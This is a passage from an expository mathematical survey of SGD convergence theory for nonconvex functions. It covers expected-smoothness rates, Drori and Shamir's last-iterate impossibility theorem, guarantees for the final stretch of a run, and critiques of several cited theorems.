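To handle the compounding, Khaled and Richtárik multiply the inequality for step t by a weight w_t before adding. They choose w_t = w_{t−1}/(1 + LAη²), so that w_t(1 + LAη²)δ_t equals w_{t−1}δ_t and cancels against the inequality for the previous step. What remains is

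(η/2) Σ w_t E‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ w_0Δ + (LCη²/2) Σ w_t.

Each weight is at least w_T = w_0/(1 + LAη²)^T, so the sum of the weights is at least T times this. Dividing by η Σ w_t/2 gives

min_t E‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ(1 + LAη²)^T/(ηT) + LCη.

If η stays fixed while T grows, the power (1 + LAη²)^T grows exponentially and the bound becomes useless, though SGD itself may still perform well. For the pair x² and 0, f is 1-smooth and A = 2, so with η = 0.1 the factor is 1.02, which compounds to about 400 million over 1,000 steps. Yet E f(x_t) is multiplied by 0.82 at every step, because the gradient lowers f by far more than the noise raises it. This decrease isn't guaranteed for nonconvex functions, whose gradient may be small even where f is large.

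The power is at most exp(LAη²T), so it stays below e if η ≤ 1/√(LAT). In the same example, this limit is about 0.022 for 1,000 steps. A step size of smaller order than 1/√T would also keep the power bounded, but it would make 1/(ηT) larger than necessary. With η = 1/√(LAT), both terms of the bound are of order 1/√T, as in the classical guarantee.

In terms of ε, Khaled and Richtárik guarantee that min_t E‖∇f(x_t)‖ ≤ ε once

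T ≥ (12LΔ/ε²) · max{B, 12AΔ/ε², 2C/ε²},

with a step size equal to the smallest of 1/√(LAT), 1/(LB) and ε²/(2LC). Exact gradients have A = C = 0 and B = 1, which recovers the ε⁻² rate of gradient descent. Strong growth gives ε⁻² too. Bounded variance gives 24LΔσ²/ε⁴, three times the number in the direct derivation. When A is positive the requirement includes 144LAΔ²/ε⁴, so the guarantee takes order ε⁻⁴ steps even if C = 0.

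The rate keeps its order because the noise is bounded on average over the run. With steps of order 1/√T, the expected gap never exceeds a constant multiple of Δ + C/A. Expected smoothness then limits the mean squared norm of the stochastic gradient to order AΔ + C, apart from the B term, which small steps absorb. The quantity AΔ + C replaces σ² in the rate. No analysis can improve the exponent under expected smoothness in general, because the bounded-variance problems used to prove the ε⁻⁴ lower bound also satisfy expected smoothness.

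### Step sizes that vary

If the step size changes during the run, the same cancellation works with weights w_t = w_{t−1}/(1 + LAη_t²). The weights appear only in the proof and don't change SGD itself. Over the whole run, they shrink by a factor of at most exp(LA Σ η_t²), which stays bounded as the number of steps grows if the squared step sizes are summable.

For η_t = c/√t, the squared step sizes sum to about c² ln T, so the weights may shrink like a negative power of T. Dutta and colleagues avoid this by taking c² below 1/(LA ln(T + 1)), but this adds a logarithmic factor to the rate, and the step size again depends on T.

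Kawamoto and Iiduka (2025), in *Convergence Analysis of SGD under Expected Smoothness*, work out what the condition gives for general step-size sequences. If η_max is the largest step size, LBη_max < 2, and M is the largest expected gap during the run, they prove

min_t E‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ [2Δ + (2LAM + LC) Σ η_t²] / [(2 − LBη_max) Σ η_t].

When Σ η_t² has a finite value Q over an endless run, they also prove

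M ≤ exp(LAQ)(Δ + LCQ/2).

For the pair x² and 0 with η_t = 0.5/t, Q is about 0.41, so the expected gap never exceeds 2.3Δ.

These two bounds give rates that do not require choosing T in advance. For η_t proportional to 1/t^a with 1/2 < a < 1, the smallest expected squared gradient norm is of order T^(a−1), which approaches T^(−1/2) as a approaches 1/2. For η_t proportional to 1/t, it is only of order 1/ln T, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps. Lei and colleagues had already proved the T^(a−1) rate for non-negative smooth losses. They also came within a logarithmic factor of T^(−1/2) with step sizes proportional to 1/√(t ln^b(t + 1)), where b > 1.

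For constant and cosine schedules, the sum of the squared step sizes grows with T, and Kawamoto and Iiduka leave M in the bound. Their summary lists both rates as O(1/T) + O(η), which holds only if M stays bounded. If T is known in advance, a constant step of 1/√(LAT) makes the squares sum to 1/(LA) and keeps M at most e(Δ + C/(2A)). On a cosine schedule that starts at η and falls to nearly zero, the squares sum to about 3η²T/8, so η must also be of order 1/√T to keep M bounded.

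The paper also contributes explicit constants. Its formulas for A, B and C under three sampling schemes match those of Khaled and Richtárik, but it adds a worked example for least-squares regression. If R is the length of the longest data vector and each step averages τ examples drawn uniformly with replacement, then A = R²/τ, B = 1 − 1/τ and C = 2A(inf f − (1/n) Σ inf f_i). A user can compute A and B from the data without running SGD.

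Kawamoto and Iiduka also trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-100 photo collection for 200 epochs (passes over the data) and estimated the constants A, B and C during training. The fitted condition closely followed the measured size of the stochastic gradients. A and C started large and fell quickly, while B rose and then levelled off. However, they refitted all three constants after every epoch, using only the latest 50 epochs, which makes a close fit easy to get. The fit therefore does not show that one set of constants works for the whole run, as the theorem requires.

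### What stays the same for the last iterate

Expected smoothness extends the theory to least-squares regression and many other finite-sum problems, but the theorem still bounds a weighted sum of squared gradient norms over the run. The weights decrease, so the last iterate x_T has the smallest weight, which is at most 1/T of the total when the step size is constant.

The bound on M also covers the last iterate, but it gives E‖∇f(x_T)‖² ≤ 2LM, which does not shrink as T grows. The corresponding bound under bounded variance does not shrink either.

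Other results that avoid bounded variance have the same limitation. Lei and colleagues state their rates for the minimum over the first T iterates and remark that individual iterates are much harder to analyse. *Almost sure convergence rates for Stochastic Gradient Descent and Stochastic Heavy Ball* (Sebbouh, Gower and Defazio, 2020) uses the ABC condition to prove rates that hold with probability one, but for nonconvex functions these rates bound the lowest gradient norm along the run. Dutta and colleagues argue that new noise assumptions will bring only minor improvements as long as proofs start from the same recursion, and that controlling the last few iterates will require a better inequality for a single step.

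## Why no fixed number of steps guarantees a good last iterate

For every number of steps T, there is a smooth function and a starting point from which gradient descent with exact gradients ends at a point where the gradient is large. Drori and Shamir prove this and extend it to noisy gradients in high dimension. Because the problem arises even without noise, stronger assumptions about the noise cannot guarantee a good last iterate.

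### How a small slope grows

In one dimension, the cause is the one Diakonikolas and Wang point to: where f curves downward, moving downhill makes the slope steeper. To see by how much, apply the mean value theorem to f′ over one step from x_t to x_{t+1} = x_t − ηf′(x_t). For some z between the two points,

f′(x_{t+1}) = (1 − ηf″(z)) f′(x_t).

If f″(z) ≥ 0 and η ≤ 1/L, the factor in brackets lies between 0 and 1, so the slope cannot grow. If f″(z) is negative, the factor exceeds 1 and can be as large as 1 + ηL. With L = 2 and η = 0.1, the slope can grow by 20% per step, so even a slope of 0.0002 can reach 1 in as few as 47 steps.

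On convex functions, gradient descent with step size 1/L never increases the gradient norm, and Diakonikolas and Wang use this to bound the last gradient. They show that k‖∇f(x)‖²/L + f(x), where x is the point reached after k steps, never increases with k, which implies ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ 2LΔ/(2k + 1). Without convexity, the gradient norm may rise, and the factor k multiplies that increase, so the argument fails. Only the function value is sure to decrease. For the same reason, *Convex and Non-convex Optimization Under Generalized Smoothness* (2023), which lets the curvature bound grow with the gradient norm, tracks the function value in its nonconvex analysis.

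### Drori and Shamir's Theorem 1

The theorem concerns a deterministic algorithm that starts at x_1, receives a stochastic gradient g_t = ∇f(x_t) + ξ_t at each of T steps, and then returns a point x_out. The noise ξ_t has mean zero and variance at most σ², as before. The output could be the last iterate, the average of the iterates or something more complicated, provided that the algorithm meets two conditions:

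- There is a finite number C_T, depending only on T, such that as long as every stochastic gradient is zero, the algorithm stays within distance C_T of x_1. If all T of them are zero, x_out also lies within C_T of x_1.
- Each iterate is a fixed continuous function of the earlier iterates and stochastic gradients, and so is x_out.

Then for any δ between 0 and 1, and any noise of this kind, there exist a dimension d, a twice-differentiable function f on d-dimensional space and a start x_1 for which

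‖∇f(x_out)‖ ≥ 1/2 with probability at least 1 − δ.

The function has a 2-Lipschitz gradient and a 4-Lipschitz Hessian, and f(x_1) − inf f ≤ 1. Without noise, d = 1 is enough.

SGD with step sizes fixed in advance meets both conditions. It does not move when the gradient is zero, so C_T = 0, and each update is continuous in x_t and g_t. The theorem therefore covers every such schedule, including those that decay to zero at step T.

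### The proof without noise

Drori and Shamir use an S-shaped function s that equals −1/2 for x ≤ −1, rises to 1/2 at x = 1, and stays there. Its slope is

- 0 for |x| ≥ 1,
- 2(1 − |x|)² for 1/2 ≤ |x| ≤ 1,
- 1 − 2x² for |x| ≤ 1/2.

The slope is steepest at x = 0, where it equals 1.

If gradient descent starts at x_1 = 1, where the slope is zero, it never moves, so x_T = 1. Likewise, a run that starts at −1 has x_T = −1. Each iterate is a continuous function of the one before, so x_T is a continuous function of x_1. By the intermediate value theorem, some start between −1 and 1 gives x_T = 0, where the slope is 1.

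For other algorithms that meet the two conditions, the same argument works with starting points 1 + C_T and −1 − C_T. These are far enough out that the algorithm receives only zero gradients and returns a point on the flat end where it started.

Rescaling s extends the example to any L and Δ. The function Δ·s(x√(L/(2Δ))) is L-smooth, has an initial gap of at most Δ, and has squared slope LΔ/2 at the origin. So for every T, some run ends with ‖∇f(x_T)‖² = LΔ/2. When η ≤ 1/L, the function value never rises, so the inequality ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ 2L(f(x) − inf f) gives ‖∇f(x_T)‖² ≤ 2LΔ. The worst-case squared gradient norm is therefore at least a quarter of this trivial bound, however large T is.

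The same argument works without exactly flat ends, for any smooth function of one variable with two stationary points and a slope between them. Gradient descent with a constant step size doesn't move from either stationary point, so for every T, some start between them reaches the steepest point between them after T steps. The spam filter from the first section has only one stationary point, but its slope fades so quickly to the right that distant starts barely move and so act like a second stationary point. With η = 0.1 and T = 10,000, exact gradient descent from a start near w = 3.84, where the slope is about 0.0005, ends near w = 0.45. The slope there is 0.20, the steepest anywhere to the right of the minimum.

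### The example in numbers

Suppose gradient descent runs on s with η = 0.1 from x = 0.99. The first slope is 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002, so the first step covers only 0.00002. Let u = 1 − x be the distance from the flat end at x = 1. While u is below 1/2, each step increases it by 0.2u², which lowers 1/u by about 0.2. Since 1/u starts at 100 and must fall to 2, reaching x = 1/2 takes about 494 steps. Six more steps bring the run to x ≈ 0.04, where the slope is 0.996.

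| Start | First slope | Steps until x is near 0 | Slope there | Average squared slope up to there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 48 | about 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.0002 | 500 | about 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.000002 | about 5,000 | about 1 | 0.001 |

The squared slopes add up to a little over 5 in all three runs, so their average falls in inverse proportion to the length of the run, as the classical guarantee requires. However, the last slope is no smaller in the longer runs.

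For small steps, the bad starting point is at about 1 − 1/(2S), where S is the sum of the step sizes. Running longer or changing the step-size schedule moves this point but does not remove it.

Averaging the iterates also moves the problem without removing it. If the run starts near 0.98 and takes 500 steps, it crosses the origin about halfway through and ends near −0.98, where the slope is below 0.001. The last iterate is fine, but the average of the iterates is close to 0, where the slope is 1.

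### Noise in high dimension

When there is noise, Drori and Shamir apply s only to the coordinate of x with the least noise. The variances in the d coordinates add up to at most σ² at each step, and so to at most Tσ² over T steps. Some coordinate therefore has a variance of at most Tσ²/d at every step. By Chebyshev's inequality, if d is large enough, the noise in that coordinate stays tiny throughout the run with probability as close to 1 as desired. Because the algorithm is continuous, the coordinate then stays close to its noise-free path, which ends at 0, so the final gradient norm is close to 1 and therefore above 1/2.

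The theorem does not specify d, which depends strongly on the function. On s, a small displacement grows in proportion to the slope, so it grows about 5,000-fold between 0.99 and the origin. By a rough calculation, if σ = 1 and the noise is spread evenly over the coordinates, a 500-step run needs several hundred million coordinates to end reliably on the steep part.

The construction needs far fewer coordinates if f has a long stretch with a constant slope of 0.14 before the drop, instead of a flat upper end. A run that starts about 7 units before the drop takes about 500 steps to reach it. Noise shifts the arrival time by much less than on s, because the run never passes through a region where the slope is almost zero. About 3,000 coordinates are then enough, which is small for a neural network, but Δ rises from 1 to about 2.

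### What may depend on T

In Theorem 1, T comes first, and the function and the start come afterwards. If the order is reversed, the conclusion fails. For a fixed f and x_1, exact gradient descent with η ≤ 1/L satisfies

Σ ‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ/η,

however long it runs, so the gradient must tend to zero. (With noise, similar limit results hold for suitable decreasing steps.) With Δ = 1 and η = 0.1, the sum is at most 20, so at most 80 iterates can have a gradient norm of 1/2 or more. Nothing in L, Δ or η limits how late those iterates come.

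In the one-dimensional proof, the same function s works for every T, and only the starting point changes. Alternatively, the start can stay at 0 while the graph of s shifts sideways, so always starting from the same point does not help. Assuming that x_1 is close to a minimiser does not help either, because every start in the table is less than 2 away from a minimiser.

Choosing the start at random makes a large final slope unlikely on s. After 500 steps, the slope exceeds 1/2 only for starts between about 0.98987 and 0.99012. A start drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 lands in this interval about once in 8,000 draws.

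But a random start also fails on a different function. This function has a second S-shaped drop above the first, with a gently sloping terrace between them, and the start is drawn uniformly from the steep middle of the upper drop, an interval of width 1. With η = 0.1, gradient descent crosses this interval in about 12 steps, so any two starts are at most about 12 steps apart on the same downhill path. They remain the same number of steps apart while crossing the terrace. If the terrace has the right slope, nearly all of them are on the steep middle of the lower drop at step T. Δ is a little over 2, and the adversary needs to know T and the distribution of the start, but not the start itself.

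### Ways around the theorem

Ghadimi and Lan avoid this problem by giving up the last iterate and returning a randomly chosen one. This works because the function and the start are fixed before the algorithm draws the index. Every index has some bad starts, but no start is bad for most indices. In the run from 0.99, only 20 of the 501 iterates have a slope above 0.1, so a random draw avoids them 96% of the time.

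Drori and Shamir remark that their proof also covers algorithms that add their own noise to the iterates, as long as this noise has finite variance and a fixed distribution. The proof still works because, in a high enough dimension, some coordinate has hardly any of this added noise either.

Choosing the output by comparing gradients avoids the problem because the output no longer depends continuously on the start. With exact gradients, suppose the user takes 500 steps on s and returns the iterate with the smallest slope. This is the first point if the start is just above 0.98, and the last point, near −0.98, if the start is just below it. The output therefore jumps from one side to the other as the start decreases past 0.98, without passing through the steep middle. With noisy gradients, the comparison needs extra samples.

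A discontinuous update is not enough by itself, though. Normalised gradient descent moves a distance η in the direction of −∇f at every step, however small the gradient is, so its update is discontinuous where the gradient vanishes. From any start strictly between −1 and 1, it reaches the lower flat end of s within 20 steps of size 0.1. But if the upper end has a slope of, say, 0.001 and the method starts there, 50 units from the origin, then after 500 steps it is at the origin, where the slope is 1, and Δ has grown by only about 0.05.

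The ball-based stopping rule of Fang and colleagues is also discontinuous. A slight change in the starting point can determine whether an iterate leaves the ball, and therefore which iterates the algorithm averages. They monitor distance rather than the decrease in f because estimating a function value accurately enough takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. Unlike the bounds that Theorem 1 rules out, their step count depends on the dimension, though only logarithmically. Their assumption of a Lipschitz Hessian cannot explain why Theorem 1 does not apply to their method, since Drori and Shamir's function has one too.

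### Noise in a fixed dimension

Theorem 1 also leaves open the case where d is fixed and the noise has some minimum variance in every direction. The proof relies on a nearly noise-free coordinate, which does not exist in this case. Noise then makes different runs reach a steep stretch at different times, so they cannot all be there at step T.

In the spam filter example, exact gradient descent from w = 3.84 with η = 0.1 is at its steepest point after 10,000 steps. SGD drawing one email per step typically reaches that point a few hundred steps earlier or later, and the slope stays above 0.1 for only about 80 steps. By a rough estimate, one run in eight still has a slope above 0.1 at step 10,000.

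Noise therefore makes the failure less likely, but its probability can fall slowly as T grows. One example uses a function of one variable, noise with constant variance and the classical step size of order T^(−1/2). The function has a terrace with slope of order T^(−1/4) and length of order T^(1/4), so its height stays constant as T grows, and the terrace ends in a steep drop. Crossing the terrace takes about T steps, and noise spreads the arrival times over a range of order T^(3/4). The steep drop lasts on the order of T^(1/2) steps, so the fraction of runs that stop on it is of order T^(−1/4).

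In this example E‖∇f(x_T)‖² is therefore at least of order T^(−1/4), while the classical bound on the average over the run is of order T^(−1/2). The expected unsquared norm is of order T^(−1/4) for both. So even if noise in a fixed dimension makes a last-iterate guarantee possible, any such bound on the expected square with this step size must be weaker than the classical one.

### Restricting the function

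The remaining option is to assume more about f. Convexity rules out the downward curvature that makes slopes grow, and SGD then has last-iterate guarantees even with noise. For smooth convex problems, Garrigos, Cortild and colleagues (2025), in *Last-Iterate Complexity of SGD for Convex and Smooth Stochastic Problems*, prove a rate of T^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, without assuming bounded variance. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Unbounded Problems* (2026) obtains ln T/√T when T is not known in advance and 1/√T when it is. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition allows some nonconvex functions, but it excludes s, which has a flat upper end far above its minimum. Either assumption may be false for a given function.

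*Stochastic Approximation Beyond Gradient for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Dieuleveut, Fort and colleagues, 2023) is sometimes cited for the claim that nonconvex functions in general allow no such guarantee. The survey covers stochastic approximation, a family of methods, including SGD, that look for a zero of a function from noisy evaluations. Dutta and colleagues cite it for a common view that, without heavily modifying SGD, one cannot guarantee that the last iterate converges at the classical rate. Dieuleveut and colleagues make a weaker claim in their passage on last iterates. They observe that the standard analysis applies to a random iterate, although most practitioners use the last one.

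Dieuleveut and colleagues add that, for convex functions, a careful piecewise-constant schedule gives the last iterate the same 1/√T rate, but that this approach relies on the gradient structure and does not extend to their general setting. This limitation applies to the proof technique and does not prove that a last-iterate guarantee is impossible. They also prove a last-iterate bound of order 1/T under assumptions that hold for strongly convex functions.

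Drori and Shamir's impossibility result is stronger than the view Dutta and colleagues report, because it rules out every rate, not just the classical one. Dutta and colleagues also call last-iterate convergence for nonconvex functions an open problem, but Theorem 1 had already settled it for bounds that depend only on L, Δ, σ and T.

### Whether a worst-case start is a fair test

A guarantee has to hold for every function in its class, so one bad start for each T is enough to refute it. In practice, nobody picks a start to suit the number of steps, and a round number such as 10,000 has no particular connection to when a run crosses a steep stretch. In the run from 0.99, the slope exceeds 0.1 for only about 37 steps, and stopping 20 steps before or after the steepest point would have given a slope below 0.1.

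If T is unrelated to f and x_1 in this way, the last iterate behaves much like a random one, so the classical guarantee is a reasonable guide to it. But people may choose T in a way that depends on f or x_1. For example, someone who stops as soon as the loss begins to drop quickly is choosing a steep point.

Experiments give some support to the optimistic view. Dutta and colleagues ran SGD on logistic regression with a nonconvex penalty and found that, in long enough runs, almost all the late iterates met a threshold of 0.1. For a small neural network classifying handwritten digits, all the late iterates met a threshold of 1. That threshold is loose, and the network uses ReLU units, which make its loss nonsmooth, so Theorem 1 does not apply directly to it. The logistic regression curves are averages over ten runs, so if only one run crossed a steep stretch, the average would show a tenth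 of the spike.

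## Stationary points in the final stretch of a run

Drori and Shamir's examples have a large gradient at the last iterate, but the gradient cannot stay large for long during a run, because the classical guarantee bounds the sum of the squared gradient norms. Dutta and colleagues use this bound to prove a guarantee for the final stretch, defined as the last fraction q of the T steps. Under expected smoothness, with a constant step size of order 1/√T, at least one step in the final stretch has E‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ ε once T is of order 1/(q²ε²).

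Here ε bounds the expected squared norm, not the norm itself.

### Keeping only the last terms of the sum

Write r_t for E‖∇f(x_t)‖². If LBη ≤ 1, adding the one-step inequalities under expected smoothness, with weight (1 + LAη²)^(T−t) for step t, gives

Σ (1 + LAη²)^(T−t) r_t ≤ (2Δ/η)(1 + LAη²)^T + (C/(Aη))((1 + LAη²)^T − 1).

The step size η = √(ln 3/(LAT)) keeps (1 + LAη²)^T at or below 3. Every power on the left is at least 1, so

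Σ r_t ≤ K√T, where K = 2(3Δ + C/A)√(LA/ln 3).

So far this is the classical argument. Now drop every term except the last qT. The terms are non-negative, so the remaining ones still add up to at most K√T. Their average is at most K/(q√T), and the smallest of them is no larger than the average. It is at most ε once

T ≥ K²/(q²ε²).

Dutta and colleagues' Theorem 3 requires eight times as many steps because its proof uses looser rounding. Setting q = 1 gives the classical rate, and halving q quadruples the number of steps.

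Under bounded variance, A = 0, so the formula for K does not apply. Instead, the classical bound with its best step size gives K = σ√(8LΔ), and the rest of the argument is the same.

For the spam filter, this K is about 0.12. Guaranteeing an expected squared slope of 0.0001 somewhere in the run takes about 1.5 million steps. With q = 5%, guaranteeing it somewhere in the final stretch takes 400 times as many, or about 590 million, of which the final stretch contains about 29 million. Under expected smoothness instead of bounded variance, with the earlier constants A = 0.62 and C = 0.28, Theorem 3 requires almost 80 billion steps. In a run of 10,000 steps, the bounded-variance argument guarantees only that the average squared slope over the last 500 steps is at most 0.024, which is above the 0.016 at the starting point.

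The factor of 400 is surprisingly large. Suppose the user leaves the parameters unchanged for the first 95% of the run, then takes qT steps of SGD with a step size chosen for qT steps. The classical guarantee for this shorter run needs T to grow by a factor of only 1/q = 20. The theorem's guarantee for the end of a full run is therefore weaker than the classical guarantee for a run that starts late.

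The difference comes from the step size, so better algebra would not remove it. With η of order 1/√T, exact gradient descent can spend the first 95% of its steps crossing an almost flat region and the last 5% descending a steady slope. Over those last qT steps, a slope of G lowers f by about ηqTG². Since f can fall by at most Δ, G² can be as large as about Δ/(ηqT), which is of order 1/(q√T), the same order as the upper bound.

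### Steps that shrink during the run, and reshuffled data

The same method works for η_t = c/√t. Under bounded variance, with c ≤ 1/L, adding the one-step inequalities gives

Σ η_t r_t ≤ 2Δ + Lσ²c²(1 + ln T).

No step size in the run is smaller than c/√T. Keeping only the final stretch and dividing by qT therefore bounds the average of r_t there by

(2Δ + Lσ²c²(1 + ln T))/(cq√T).

This is of order ln T/(q√T). For the spam filter with q = 5%, reaching the target of 0.0001 now takes about 14 billion steps, even with the best c (about 0.15).

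When A is positive and c is fixed, the shrinking weights raise the bound to order T^(LAc² − 1/2)/q, which tends to zero only if LAc² < 1/2. Dutta and colleagues avoid this in Theorem 4 by letting c depend on T.

They also treat random reshuffling, which common machine-learning libraries use instead of drawing each example independently. In each epoch, the method goes through all n examples once in a random order. With T epochs and a constant step size of order T^(−1/3), their inequality implies that the final stretch contains an epoch with expected squared gradient at most ε once T is of order 1/(√n (qε)^(3/2)), provided ε is small enough. This is of order √n/(qε)^(3/2) single-example steps, which improves on 1/(qε)² for small ε. However, the condition printed in their Theorem 7 has exponent 2, which does not match the inequality.

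### Counting the steps that miss the target

One good step among 29 million is not much of a guarantee, but the bound on the sum also limits the number of bad ones. Call a step exceptional if r_t > ε. Each exceptional step adds more than ε to a sum that is at most K√T, so the whole run has fewer than K√T/ε of them. In the worst case all of them fall in the final stretch, where they make up a share of less than

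K/(qε√T).

For fixed q and ε, this share tends to zero as T grows. In the 590-million-step run of the spam filter, at least 90% of the steps in the final stretch have an expected squared slope of at most 0.001. Guaranteeing 90% for a target of 0.0001 takes 59 billion steps.

Dutta and colleagues prove their density result in a slightly different way, by keeping the powers of 1 + LAη² on the left of the sum. If N is the number of exceptional steps in the final stretch, the powers attached to them add up to at least 1 + (1 + LAη²) + … + (1 + LAη²)^(N−1), so

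ε((1 + LAη²)^N − 1)/(LAη²) ≤ (2/η)(3Δ + C/A).

Solving for N gives

N ≤ ln(1 + 2Lη(3AΔ + C)/ε)/ln(1 + LAη²).

For large T this agrees with the direct count K√T/ε. Theorem 5 as printed omits the ε inside the logarithm and has q ln(1 + LAη²) instead. This looks like a misprint. With η of order 1/√T, the printed lower bound on the share of good steps becomes negative as T grows, so it cannot support the claim that the share approaches 1.

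Theorem 5 also places no condition on the constant step size, but its proof needs (1 + LAη²)^(T+1) ≤ 3, which forces η to shrink as T grows. With a fixed step size the claim is false. One counterexample is f(x) = x²/2 with noise of +1 or −1, equally likely, added to each gradient. Expected smoothness holds with A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. With η = 0.1, r_t tends to η/(2 − η) ≈ 0.053, so if ε = 0.01, every late step is exceptional, however long the run.

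For step sizes proportional to 1/√t, Theorem 6 puts the exceptional share at order 1/√T. Its proof is invalid because it needs a lower bound on the final weight, which is at most 1, but uses a number greater than 1. The direct count still gives a similar bound, with an extra factor of ln T. Each exceptional step adds more than εc/√T to Σ η_t r_t, so under bounded variance the exceptional share is at most of order ln T/(qε√T).

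### The shortest stretch the method covers

The argument does not require the stretch to be a fixed fraction of the run. The average of r_t over the last m steps is at most K√T/m, a bound that tends to zero only if m grows faster than √T. For the spam filter with T = 10 billion, the bounds are as follows.

| Length of the stretch | m | Bound on the average squared slope |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of T | 500,000,000 | 0.000024 |
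| T^(3/4) | about 32,000,000 | 0.0004 |
| √T | 100,000 | 0.12 |
| ln T | 23 | about 530 |
| 1 (the last iterate) | 1 | about 12,000 |

The bottom three rows are useless, since the simple bound from the function value already gives 0.037 for every iterate.

Dutta and colleagues remark, however, that the last ln T steps also have a rate of order 1/√T, and that the rate disappears only when the stretch has constant length. This does not follow from the inequality behind their Theorem 3, which gives √T/ln T. It relies on their Theorem 2, whose proof contains an error. For a constant step size, the proof has to evaluate the sum of the powers over steps k to T, which is

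((1 + LAη²)^(T−k+1) − 1)/(LAη²).

The proof drops the −1. Dropping it hardly matters when the power is large, but over a short stretch the power is barely above 1, so subtracting 1 leaves almost nothing. The correct sum over the last ten steps is about 10. Without the −1, it is about T/ln 3, or 91% of the number of steps in the whole run. The same proof would also cover k = T and show that the last iterate converges at the classical rate, which Drori and Shamir's theorem rules out.

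The remark itself is false, because Drori and Shamir's S-shaped function s is a counterexample. Its slope is at least 1/2 everywhere between x = 1/2 and x = −1/2. Exact gradient descent with η = 1/√T moves at most 1/√T per step and takes about 1.25√T steps to cross this interval. Since x_T depends continuously on the starting point, some starting point gives x_T = −1/2. For T = 10,000, the last 125 or so iterates of that run are all on the steep part, while ln T is only about 9. A final stretch of order √T is therefore the best possible for this step size, up to constants.

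### Averages over runs and single runs

The quantity r_t is the squared gradient norm at step t, averaged over all possible runs. If r_t ≤ ε, at most a tenth of the runs have a squared gradient norm above 10ε at that step, but a user with one run cannot tell from the theorem whether it is among them. Different runs can also have large gradients at different steps.

The counting argument extends to single runs. By Markov's inequality, the probability that ‖∇f(x_t)‖² exceeds ε is at most r_t/ε. Adding these probabilities bounds the average number of steps above the threshold in one run by K√T/ε. Applying Markov's inequality again, with probability at least 1 − Λ, such steps make up at most K/(Λqε√T) of the final stretch. In the spam-filter example, with 590 million steps per run, at least half of all runs have a squared gradient norm above 0.001 in no more than 20% of the final stretch.

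This is weaker than Dutta and colleagues' wording suggests. They write that the tail will "almost surely" produce ε-stationary points, but they use the phrase in its everyday sense, to mean that nearly all late steps are ε-stationary. None of their theorems is an almost sure result, and their set of ε-stationary steps is not random, since it depends only on the numbers r_t.

In a later paper, *Last-Iterate Stationarity of Muon with Finitely Many Newton-Schulz Iterations*, Li and Tan (2026) prove a version that holds with probability one. Muon is an optimiser for training large language models that averages recent gradients and then transforms the average with a few steps of a matrix iteration. The gradient norm has density-one rate ρ_t if, for every constant a > 0, the share of the first T steps t at which it exceeds aρ_t tends to zero as T grows. For Muon with noisy gradients and suitable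 schedules, Li and Tan prove that the gradient norm has a density-one rate that is a negative power of t along almost every run.

The key lemma concerns any sequence of non-negative numbers, so it also applies to SGD. Assume bounded variance and step sizes η_t = c/t^p with 1/2 < p < 1 and c ≤ 1/L. The expected value of Σ η_t‖∇f(x_t)‖² is then at most 2Δ + Lσ² Σ η_t², which is finite, so the sum itself is finite with probability one. If the gradient norm exceeded a fixed multiple of t^(−(1−p)/2) at a fixed share of the steps between T and 2T, each of these steps would add at least an amount of order 1/T to the sum, and together they would add at least a fixed positive amount. This can happen for only finitely many doublings of T, because otherwise the sum would be infinite.

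So SGD has the density-one rate t^(−(1−p)/2). As p approaches 1/2, this approaches t^(−1/4), the classical rate for the unsquared norm. The user does not have to choose T in advance, and the result also covers the final stretch, where the exceptional share is at most 1/q times the share in the whole run. Unlike the count for a constant step size, the result does not bound how many steps it takes for the share to become small.

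Li and Tan also show that such a rate cannot be extended to every late step. They construct a function of one variable whose slope is positive everywhere. The slope fades as x moves left, except at narrow bumps. At the k-th bump it is at least 1/k, and the distance to that bump grows like e^(k²/5). Muon with exact gradients keeps moving left, and its gradient tends to zero. But it needs at least order e^(k²/5) steps to reach the k-th bump, and it cannot step over the middle of a late bump. The slope is therefore of order at least 1/√(ln t) at arbitrarily late steps t, and this bound decays more slowly than any fixed negative power of t. The function has the same effect on exact gradient descent with a small constant step size, because each step near a bump is shorter than the bump's width.

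### Experiments on late iterates

Dutta and colleagues tested their claims on two problems. The first is logistic regression on a1a, a benchmark data set with 1,605 examples and 123 features. They made the problem nonconvex by adding the penalty λ Σ x_j²/(1 + x_j²) with λ = 0.5. They tried several batch sizes, up to the full data set, and averaged the curves over ten runs. They found that late iterates met a threshold of 0.1. They also measured the share of good steps in the last 20% of a run for the stricter ε = 0.01, and it rose towards 1 as T grew, both for ordinary SGD and for random reshuffling.

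This agrees with the counting argument, but the problem may be easy. The penalty curves downward only where some parameter is larger than 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 in absolute value. The logistic loss is convex, so a run whose parameters all stay below that size never enters the nonconvex region of the function.

The second problem is classifying handwritten digits from MNIST with a network that has one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units. The network was trained on 42,000 images, and the full gradient was computed over all of them so that batch noise did not affect the measurement. The late iterates met the loose threshold of 1 both in a single run and in the average of ten runs.

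### Choosing an output from the final stretch

The theory supports changing Ghadimi and Lan's random output so that, before the run, the user draws R uniformly from only the last qT step numbers. The average of r_t over this final stretch is at most K/(q√T), so E‖∇f(x_R)‖² is too. With q = 5%, the user discards at most 5% of the computation, while a draw from the whole run discards half of it on average. However, the bound is 20 times as large as for a draw from the whole run. In both cases, the step size may depend on T but not on R.

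Dutta and colleagues argue that their result clarifies why practitioners keep the last iterate rather than a random one, but the proof gives no reason to prefer late steps. The same bound holds for any other set of qT steps, including the first 5% of the run. If anything, the inequalities give tighter bounds for early steps. With a constant step size, the powers of 1 + LAη² are up to three times as large at the start as at the end. With η_t = c/√t, the step sizes in the first 5% of the run add up to almost nine times those in the last 5%, so the bound on the average of r_t, weighted by step size, is almost nine times lower for the first 5%. If late iterates are better in practice, as the experiments suggest, the reason must be some property of the function that the proof doesn't use.

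The last iterate is the case m = 1, where the bound is K√T. The count allows x_T to be one of the exceptional steps, and it is one on the S-shaped function when the start is badly chosen.

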